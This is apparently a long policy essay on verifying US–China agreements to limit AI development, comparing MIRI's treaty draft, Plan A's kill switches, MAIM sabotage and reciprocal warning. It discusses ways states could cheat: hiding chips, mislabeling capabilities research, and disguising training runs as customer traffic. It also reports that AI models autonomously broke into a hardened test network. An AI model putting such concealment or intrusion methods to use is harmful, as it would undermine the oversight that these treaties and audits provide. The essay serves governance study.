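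A sudden breakthrough would be worse. If a new method made training 100 times more efficient, 500,000 hidden chips could do what 50 million did before. The declared projects would keep their advantage if they used the method too, but the ceiling might forbid that. The team replies that large jumps achievable with much less computing power than the frontier uses have been rare, and that nothing in Plan A would make them more common. This is a reasonable guess about any given year, but the plan has to last more than ten years, which gives a rare jump more chances to happen.

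Some critics would restrict publication instead, much as MIRI proposes. Another participant answered that the American and Chinese governments would then both know the dangerous algorithm, and each could run it without telling the other. Alexander accepts in Astral Codex Ten that such deals become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, since anyone could hide a few of them. He gives this as one reason to finish the work within a few decades.

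### Mutually assured compute destruction

Letting declared computing power grow makes a secret breakout harder but an open one faster. Kokotajlo says that if the deal collapsed after some years, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times more chips than before. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, from the plan's own team, reports that the researcher Tom Davidson calls these extra chips "dry tinder." Forbidden work that would have taken a year with the chips that existed when the deal was signed might take five weeks with ten times as many, and four days with a hundred times as many. Real research would not speed up in exact proportion to the number of chips, but the warning time would still shrink a great deal.

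The team's solution is to make the new chips easy to destroy. Each government would hold kill switches for the data centers the other builds after the deal. Each could also build its data centers in third countries near its rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. China could then destroy American chips without attacking the United States, and ideally without killing anyone. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

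A government that broke out openly would expect to lose its new chips almost at once, and would probably destroy its rival's in return. Both would be left with roughly as many chips as they had before the deal, so neither could use years of permitted growth to win a sudden race. In the earlier example, the breakout time would return to a year. In practice it would probably be shorter, because the switches cannot destroy training methods published since the deal, and copies of the new models might survive on older chips.

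The idea is similar to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and two co-authors proposed in 2025. In their version, states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Plan A goes further by having each side make its own data centers vulnerable.

Deterrence also needs a clear signal that somebody has broken the rules. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that an AI breakout would look more like a dispute among experts who often disagree. This is a serious problem if inspectors remain and the two sides disagree about whether a training run is dangerous, but less of one if a government expels the inspectors, which everyone would notice.

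A country whose economy depended less on AI might also use the switches to destroy everyone's chips and gain an advantage, and a reckless leader might do so in an unrelated crisis. Governments that foresee this may refuse to sign. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman adds that vulnerability does not necessarily make two rivals stable. He also argues that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient sites, though both have interests of their own.

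Governments could limit a data center while leaving its chips in place. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the fast cables between server racks with slow ones.

### Whether the deal would last

The team is more worried about the deal collapsing than about a secret project. It puts the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens by 2040 at around 50 percent, five times its estimate for a successful secret project. Alexander points out that START and New START together lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He concludes that the two countries should get what they want from Plan A within a decade or two.

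One problem is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that two governments are unlikely to put their economies at each other's mercy if their leaders can resolve arguments only by threatening each other. Kokotajlo replied that public research and mutual vulnerability would still be an improvement on the present, and that he would welcome a better structure. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when the Americans and Soviets coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. However, that alliance had a common enemy and broke down after that enemy was defeated.

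China might also see no need for a deal. According to the critique, the American lead is about eight months, and Chinese leaders probably would not regard this as fatal. Kokotajlo replies that whichever country falls behind will have more reason to sign, but this is true only if its leaders know they are behind and think it matters.

Several readers asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A would not dismantle the chip industry instead, an option that Scher and colleagues also considered. One reader guessed that a new race would then take 10 to 20 years to start. The AI Futures Project said this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that hidden chips would matter more. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be tiny compared with 200 million declared chips, but it might be the most powerful AI project in the world if there were no declared chips. The reader replied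 that the secret project's AI would also have fewer resources to take over, because there would be no giant data centers or armies of robots.

One proposed compromise would limit growth in computing power more tightly and rely less on slowing algorithmic progress. It would be easier to enforce and leave less computing power available for a rapid breakout, but declared projects would have a smaller lead over any hidden one.

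### Pacing the companies first

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responded in August with measures the United States could adopt on its own. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should adopt them before inviting China to do the same. The group expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer good methods to steal.

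One measure would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as using another 5 percent of computing power for that purpose. Another measure would bar companies from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research, so that each new model could not immediately speed up work on the next. Both are weaker than Plan A because they restrict how companies use chips without limiting how many they have, and a company could quickly reverse them.

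In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how to check such a limit. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and with what data. AI systems and staff would sort the jobs by whether they could make models more capable, and work that improved both safety and capability would count toward the limit. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In one example, a slowdown cuts the share of computing power used for capabilities research from 66 percent to 20 percent, with 51 percent going to customers.

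Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They are particularly worried that firms would use outside computing power or mislabel capabilities research. They estimate that additional measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent, even under heavy pressure.

If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a firm that reported 20 percent could be using 26 percent for capabilities research, still far below 66 percent. The same error would be harder to accept between rival states, because 6 percent of the roughly 33 million chips implied for China in the Plan A scenario is about 2 million, four times as many as the secret project has. Plan A would have foreign auditors and monitoring equipment on site, which might reduce the error. Without them, a cheater could divert more computing power by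 mislabeling work in a declared data center than by hiding chips.

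## The case against relying on limits

MIRI's draft and Plan A both depend on inspectors catching a serious violation in time to stop it. Some researchers who also consider superintelligence dangerous doubt that this would work. They argue that nobody could take back a forbidden model once it existed, and that FLOP are a poor guide to what a model can do. They also think a lead in AI could be worth so much that governments would cheat despite the risks.

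### Why cheating might pay

When the Soviet Union dismantled its radar near Krasnoyarsk, it gave up whatever advantage the radar had brought. But a government caught cheating on an AI treaty could copy its trained model to several places if it expected a raid, and destroying the data center would leave those copies intact. Other states would usually have to act before the training run finished to deny the cheater any benefit. The copies would still need chips to run, so a coalition that controlled most of the world's chips could limit how much use the cheater got from them.

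A limit on FLOP also works only as long as FLOP predicts capability. MIRI's drafters expect better training methods to weaken that link. Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a model can also gain abilities without a new training run, by using more computing power when it answers. Jason Ross Arnold gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example of better methods in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). DeepSeek built the model for considerably less than American frontier models cost, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. R1 still took about four times as many FLOP as MIRI's cap would allow, so it is stronger evidence against high caps than against low ones.

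These weaknesses matter more if the reward for cheating is large. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that it could be enormous because of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. A country that began one a few months before its rivals might end up with far more capable systems and use them to invent weapons that nobody else could match.

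*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to compare such a race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state strikes first only if the prize is worth at least

*V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π*

where *I* is the upfront cost, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *π* is the chance that the first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a state with a 50 percent chance needs a prize worth 102, and one with a 10 percent chance needs a prize worth 910. Missile submarines help keep the peace because they keep *π* low. The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, has no equivalent in this model. A leader that succeeds dominates its rival completely, so the rival cannot retaliate, and if the leader loses control of its AI, the rival shares the disaster. Waiting therefore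 protects nobody.

This argument depends mainly on the assumption of complete domination, which many analysts reject. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that even a country with AGI could not reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces. It could never test such an attack in realistic conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect them from networks. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal a leading American model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion could turn a short delay into a very large difference in capability. Nobody has evidence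 from a real recursion to settle this disagreement.

Some opponents of limits expect the other side to cheat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium partly for this reason. They call a treaty without verification "toothless" and expect each side to continue developing AI because it fears the other is doing so in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja write that wary rivals would want "a robust mechanism to detect and deny violations" before accepting a halt. This is an objection to unverified limits, and MIRI would agree with it.

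Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve, and that "these opposing objectives are what make meaningful arms control impossible." He is not writing about AI, and history counts against so broad a claim. In 1987 the Soviet Union had very different aims from the United States, but it still accepted American inspectors at the gate of a missile plant.

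### What else inspectors would learn

It seems obvious that no treaty can survive a large enough temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reach a different conclusion. In their model, one state can try to arm in secret while another watches. If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state complies when

*[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and so the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapons than under punishment, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its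 expected gain.

Suppose *p* is 10 percent, *S* is 10, *k* is 1 and *G* is 40. The watching state then needs a detection rate of at least 22 percent. If *G* doubles to 80, the required rate triples to 67 percent.

A bigger gain from cheating therefore requires better monitoring, but inspectors can provide it if they can go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections had no effect besides monitoring, two states could always reach a deal that suited both, even if cheating would bring a decisive weapon and the response would be slow. Under perfect monitoring, a violation would leave the other state no worse off than if it had never signed, and until then both would save the cost of arming. Effective verification is a stricter standard because the response has to deny the cheater the benefit, so two governments could rationally sign an AI treaty that doesn't meet it.

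Inspections may also reveal so many of a state's weaknesses that the inspecting side would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. Openness therefore has a maximum safe level as well as a minimum useful one. If the watched state in the example could safely open up only far enough for a 50 percent detection rate, a deal would work when *G* was 40 and fail when it was 80.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore could not reassure the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while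 Britain resisted them because they would reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of the period covered the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. However, Thielmann's account of the tonnage rules suggests that the ships' size was measured less reliably than their number.

The trade-off is worse when the forbidden items are small, resemble civilian ones or sit next to other secrets. It is also worse in closed countries, where inspectors can learn more that isn't already public. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for controlling it. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter in the 2025 collection puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and both are deeply embedded in the economy.

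Daley is a little more hopeful about computing power. He places a large training cluster between a missile silo, which is visible to satellites and clearly military, and a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster is easy to spot, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its chips, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory works.

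Plan A would partly avoid this problem by making companies publish their research methods, which would leave inspectors fewer commercial secrets to discover. It would not help with military secrets. The United States and China would also have to give up their research secrets before inspections became easier.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley accepts that satellites and automated analysis can replace some inspectors, which might ease the trade-off, but argues that the same tools would also let a rival learn more from the data it receives. A series of reports on total chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with power consumption, satellite pictures and hiring records, the reports could reveal when the next model is due. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn later by using future AI systems to analyse data it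 stores today.

Daley thinks these problems would make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what it shares, so its rival becomes less certain of its compliance. The rival then asks for more access and analyzes the data it has better, and both make the first government more afraid of spying. Domestic opponents of the treaty also push for stricter checks, a point Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In the test ban talks of early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, though seismologists had proposed neither number.

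Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment would separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the equipment had collected, kept and passed on. He also wants trusted experts to test proposed methods of cheating, so that critics could not treat every hypothetical method as proof that verification had failed. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley concedes it is still conjecture that filterability would work against a hostile state.

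He does not estimate how strong the feedback would be, and it might be weak. A device that showed only whether a run had passed a limit would give an analyst little information. The 1963 talks also show that a partial treaty is possible without agreement on inspections, since the two sides banned the tests they could detect from a distance and left out underground ones. An AI treaty might similarly cover only the largest data centers, but this would leave a secret breakout in smaller ones unmonitored.

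### Warning without a ceiling

Daley's preferred agreement, reciprocal warning, is less ambitious than a cap. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but the agreement would not limit the size of runs. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if the figures did not match.

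He thinks both governments could want this if they expected AI development to continue and neither believed that a small lead would become a lasting monopoly. The burden of an emergency effort to catch up would also have to outweigh the benefit of keeping a project secret. If a lead might be decisive, the country that was behind would still welcome the warning, but the leader would have no reason to join because it would be giving away part of its advantage.

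These conditions seem to fit China better than the United States. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that Chinese experts mostly regard the competition as gradual and think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Donald Trump's claim in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A slogan is weak evidence of policy, and Trump agreed to an AI dialogue with China the same month. But a president who believed the slogan would have little reason to warn China.

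Reciprocal warning still depends on early detection. Daley writes that a regime that finds a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." He therefore wants chips that report during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

Without a cap, however, a declared run is legal, so the other country would use the response time to catch up instead of trying to stop the run. If it learned of a three-month run on the first day, it would have three months to train a comparable model, plus however long the new model took to become a military advantage. That might be enough for a country that was six months behind and already had the chips, but it would be little use to one that had to build the data center first.

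### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which would begin without any agreement and which Plan A's kill switches resemble. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting it achieve superintelligence. The saboteur might begin by secretly degrading training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and, finally, attacks on other targets. If every government expected this, none would gamble on dominance. Governments could make this arrangement more stable by explaining what would provoke them, placing data centers away from cities and letting each other verify what they were doing.

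Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before the superintelligence exists. A state planning sabotage therefore has the same deadline as a treaty inspector. It must find the project, decide that it is dangerous, and disable it before the model is finished. At least at first, it must rely on spies and national technical means, because nobody has to declare anything or admit inspectors.

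Arnold doubts that the United States and China could observe each other well enough. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some across several sites, and Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. Progress may also come in sudden jumps. If the United States missed a Chinese breakthrough, it might lose its power to resist. If it mistook a national cloud service's chips for a superintelligence project, it might attack and start a war. Spying good enough to measure a rival's progress would also help to steal its methods, giving the rival another reason to hide them.

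Much of the argument concerns red lines, the actions that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the treaty draft, objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that this is the last point at which anyone could respond. He also expects countries to approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that an early form of automated AI research was arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents at AI companies, so governments may never find a clear starting point.

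Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has taken down the American power grid to test where that threshold lies. But unlike an attack on a power grid, the gradual automation of a research program is not something everyone would notice.

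Abecassis also considers the proposal circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with vague red lines and existing espionage, then make both more precise through talks. This is possible, though governments would have the least information in the first years.

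Other critics doubt that the sabotage would work. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argued in 2025 that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, players' sabotage slowed each other's AI projects but never stopped them. Wildeford and Delaney add that China might accept the risk of American domination rather than attack American data centers and risk nuclear war.

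Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are unusually vulnerable because they depend on huge data centers that are hard to put underground, a fragile supply chain and companies with lax security. Fixing all this would take time and slow the research. But this vulnerability may be temporary. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

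Even successful sabotage might not deter anyone. As Mazarr's RAND group pointed out, a country that stops its project under threat loses about as much as one that continues and has its project destroyed, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage could still slow the project, push the country toward less risky methods, and reveal how determined it is. This is a modest claim, and it leaves open what other governments should do about a rival that keeps going.

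The RAND group's main fear was a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence would create this danger and that MAIM would at least give it some structure. That is a good answer to someone who would let the race continue unchecked, but a weaker one to someone who prefers a treaty. They also say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. A government pursuing those forms would have to persuade its rival to accept inspections, and would again face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

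### Preparing for a world without limits

Mazarr would drop both the cap and the threat of sabotage. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance. Under his proposal, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and keep up in research. They would also protect their infrastructure and prepare their societies for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons, without restricting the pace of progress.

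Vaynman and Volpe still see a role for narrower agreements. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognizable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. The cartel would reduce the need to inspect civilian systems but would not limit their capabilities.

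Some of these measures would make limits harder to introduce later. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry to protect them from attack, which would also make chips harder for treaty inspectors to count. In the 2025 collection, Karl Mueller writes that a country cannot maximize both its protection against attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

Resilience looks most attractive if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual and no lead will be decisive. Daley thinks both sides would want reciprocal warning under similar conditions, so a government persuaded by Mazarr could pursue resilience and reciprocal warning together. Resilience would be much less useful if a recursion produced a sudden lead, or if Scher and colleagues are right that no defense would work against a superintelligence.

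## How much undetected training would be significant

MIRI, Plan A and their critics disagree partly because they differ on how much cheating would matter. In the inequality for effective verification, *s* is the smallest violation that counts as significant. Governments could measure it by the FLOP in a single training run, the cheater's share of the world's computing power, how the cheater's models compare with the best declared ones, or military effect.

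### Four ways to measure a violation

MIRI's draft measures a training run by its FLOP, as does *Taking control* (2023), an older proposal that would ban AI development above 10^24 FLOP everywhere except in one international consortium. Developers can estimate this number before a run starts, and inspectors can check it against the chips and the time used. However, training methods improve, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 again in November 2025, two years after *Taking control*. They cite an estimate of this progress which implies that a run of that size could by then do roughly what had taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023. *Taking control* anticipated this problem and made the consortium responsible for updating the threshold.

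Plan A relies mainly on shares of computing power. A share covers everything a project does with its chips and reflects what the other side has. But a hidden share can fall while the danger stays the same. If 500,000 chips stay hidden while the world's stock doubles, the hidden share halves, but the secret project can still do as much as before.

Plan A uses the share as a stand-in for relative capability because its goal is to stop a secret project from overtaking the declared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that verification would probably be much easier if only the most capable systems mattered. Evaluators already measure capability gaps in months. In internal tests in 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models anyone could download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones, and the gap later narrowed. But a gap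 of months may give little protection. If the best declared model could help someone start a pandemic, a secret model six months behind might soon be able to as well. Inspectors also can't test a model they haven't found, so they would have to rely on spies or guesswork to estimate its capability.

Brown and Nitze had military effect in mind, and so do Hendrycks and colleagues when they expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Military effect is what governments ultimately care about, but it is the hardest of the four to observe in advance. It also depends on the target, since a model that can break into computer networks is less useful against a country that has already used a similar model to find and fix its own weaknesses. Inspectors can't measure military effect at a data center, so a treaty based on it would still need to translate it into chips or FLOP.

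### The thresholds and current training runs

MIRI's cap is far below the largest training runs. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the largest known run as of July 2025 at around 4 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 3. The median projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. If that rate has held since Grok 3's release in February 2025, the largest run in December 2026 would be about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. That figure is an extrapolation, and some developers do not report how much computing power they use.

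| FLOP | Rule or training run | Multiple of MIRI's cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's draft requires approval above this size | 0.01 |
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft bans new runs above this size | 1 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act's threshold for "systemic risk" | 10 |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 20 |
| 10^26 | California's 2025 law begins to apply | 100 |
| 4 × 10^26 | Grok 3 | 400 |
| About 6 × 10^27 | Largest run in December 2026, extrapolated | 6,000 |
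| 2 × 10^29 | Possible American national project by the end of 2027 | 200,000 |

The last row is a thought experiment, not a prediction. Berg and Ho asked what the United States could train if it pooled its companies' chips and spent about as large a share of its economy as it once did on the Apollo program. They estimated that it could run about 27 million H100-equivalents for 100 days.

A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would exceed MIRI's cap tenfold but, if it started from scratch, would probably still produce a weaker model than those already on sale. The cap is therefore better understood as an early-warning threshold than as an estimate of *s*. MIRI wants to be alerted well before training reaches a dangerous scale, whatever that scale turns out to be.

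A higher threshold would be closer to the amount of training that would be dangerous, but would also leave more powerful models in circulation when the treaty began. Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by the start of 2030. A state that obtained any of these models would have a head start on a secret project.

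### Why one run's size is not enough

Suppose a state hides 500,000 H100-equivalents, as China does in one branch of Plan A's scenario. Together they could do about 2 × 10^20 useful FLOP per second, enough to repeat Grok 3's training run in 23 days or complete a run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP in about a year. The secret project would be at most a year or so behind the frontier of late 2026, judged by its largest possible run.

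This overstates what the project could do, because AI developers use a lot of computing power to work out what to train. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 66 percent of its chips for capabilities research before a slowdown. Berg and Ho also note that a much larger run usually requires preliminary experiments and trial runs, which take time no matter how many chips are available. They suspect this is one reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. A secret project that put all its chips into a single year-long run would risk spending that year on an untested design that didn't work.

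Further training has the opposite effect, because a project that starts from an existing model can skip most of the work. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-R1 and the earlier DeepSeek-V3 as one model, since DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. That is sensible for counting large runs, but an inspector who looked only for large new runs would miss a model like R1. In a month, a hundred hidden H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training, and few people expect inspectors to find a hundred chips.

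Hidden chips could also be significant without a training run if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could automate much of AI research, because the chips could run copies of it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control inference as well as training, but their draft focuses on training because inference controls would be more invasive.

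*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that small violations of different kinds could add up to a large one. For example, a state might test its methods on hidden chips, then disguise the final training run as ordinary customer traffic in a declared data center. Neither part would look significant alone, so inspectors would do better to estimate all the chip-time a state could devote to forbidden work, including time on chips at declared sites.

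### The same chips under growth and under a freeze

The 500,000 hidden chips in Plan A's scenario are 0.25 percent of the world's 200 million, or 0.5 percent of the 100 million used for AI research. The 0.5 percent figure is more useful for judging which side will make discoveries first, because chips used to serve customers contribute less to research. This comparison is accurate only if the secret project uses all its chips for research.

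Now suppose that everyone else had stopped. MIRI's draft would let the declared chips keep running existing models, so the hidden chips would still be 0.25 percent of the world's stock, but they would account for almost all frontier AI research. The secret project would have moved from far behind to first place without adding any chips. This is why Scher and colleagues say the risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion."

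Plan A's measure therefore works only while the declared projects keep advancing, and Plan A includes a long pause in the second half of the 2030s. A forum reader asked whether the declared projects would then lose their whole lead. The AI Futures Project replied that by 2040 governments in the scenario are very confident that no secret project exists, because they have better lie detectors and verification technology that protects privacy. It thought governments would very likely have found a project of that size even without these tools, though it was less sure of this. That may be right, but the ratio of 200 to 1 then protects the deal only until the pause begins. From that point, governments have to rely on having found any hidden chips.

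For the same reason, the AI Futures Project worries about 100,000 hidden chips in a world that has dismantled its chip industry. In Kokotajlo's example, talks on restarting AI development safely have dragged on for years by 2040. Meanwhile, the secret project has made its methods ten to a hundred times more efficient and is a few years away from fully automating AI research. He said it was not obvious to him which plan would work better in that situation.

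A rich state could carry out a project of this size. 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give for sixteen, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states might spend billions on cheating. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state worked to conceal them.

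One critic thought Kokotajlo was too worried, arguing that governments that had blown up their own chip factories would be truly afraid of AI and would probably not want a secret project. The critic put the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70 percent and expected other countries to bomb it. The critic also believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use and that, with the factories gone, a secret project could not replace them.

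If a fifth of the chips fail each year, 100,000 chips become about 33,000 after five years and 11,000 after ten. At the low end of Kokotajlo's example, the tenfold gain in efficiency would barely offset the lost chips. At the high end, the project could still do about ten times as much as when it began. Wear would therefore seriously weaken a small project over a decade, but would do little to stop one that needed only two or three years. A careful cheater could also keep spare chips switched off.

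The claim that frightened governments would not cheat is weaker. Another participant pointed out that a government that fears AI will agree to a lower limit, but can still gain an advantage over its rival by slightly exceeding it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. Some do, but treaties need inspectors because they cannot rely on this. The 70 percent estimate is also one person's guess, and even if it is right, there is a 30 percent chance that nobody finds the project.

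Under a freeze, a smaller number of hidden chips would be significant, because the secret project would not have to keep up with an advancing frontier. The critic's best reply is still that the secret project's AI would have few resources to take over. How much that limits the danger depends on whether a very capable AI could do serious damage using only ordinary computers and networks.

### Whether current models are already significant

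Some recent evidence on that question comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on December 1, 2026. It reported that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. In April, AISI had reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with protections such as signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. Each model started on a machine that could reach the network, but had no login details for it. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section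 by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the models only this objective and had not planted a route for them to find. The models designed experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

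Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a well-defended target:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled.
- The network had automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to an intrusion.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows defenses, including one that protects stored login details, because they worked badly in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
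- A router error let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. But AISI said a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results.

Other tests also show fast but incomplete progress. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports on attacks against real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. Outside the laboratory, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said the attackers exploited no new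 weaknesses.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this definition. But the rating describes what a model can do, while military significance depends on the balance between countries. Staff at a defense ministry would be watching for intruders and could disconnect machines, and an attacker who stole a password would still have more to do before they could disable a weapon.

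Timing also matters, because a capability can lose much of its military significance once both sides have it. A state that secretly owned GPT-6.2 Astra in April 2026 would have had a tool that no other country was known to possess. By December, OpenAI was selling the model with safeguards, and other governments knew what it could do.

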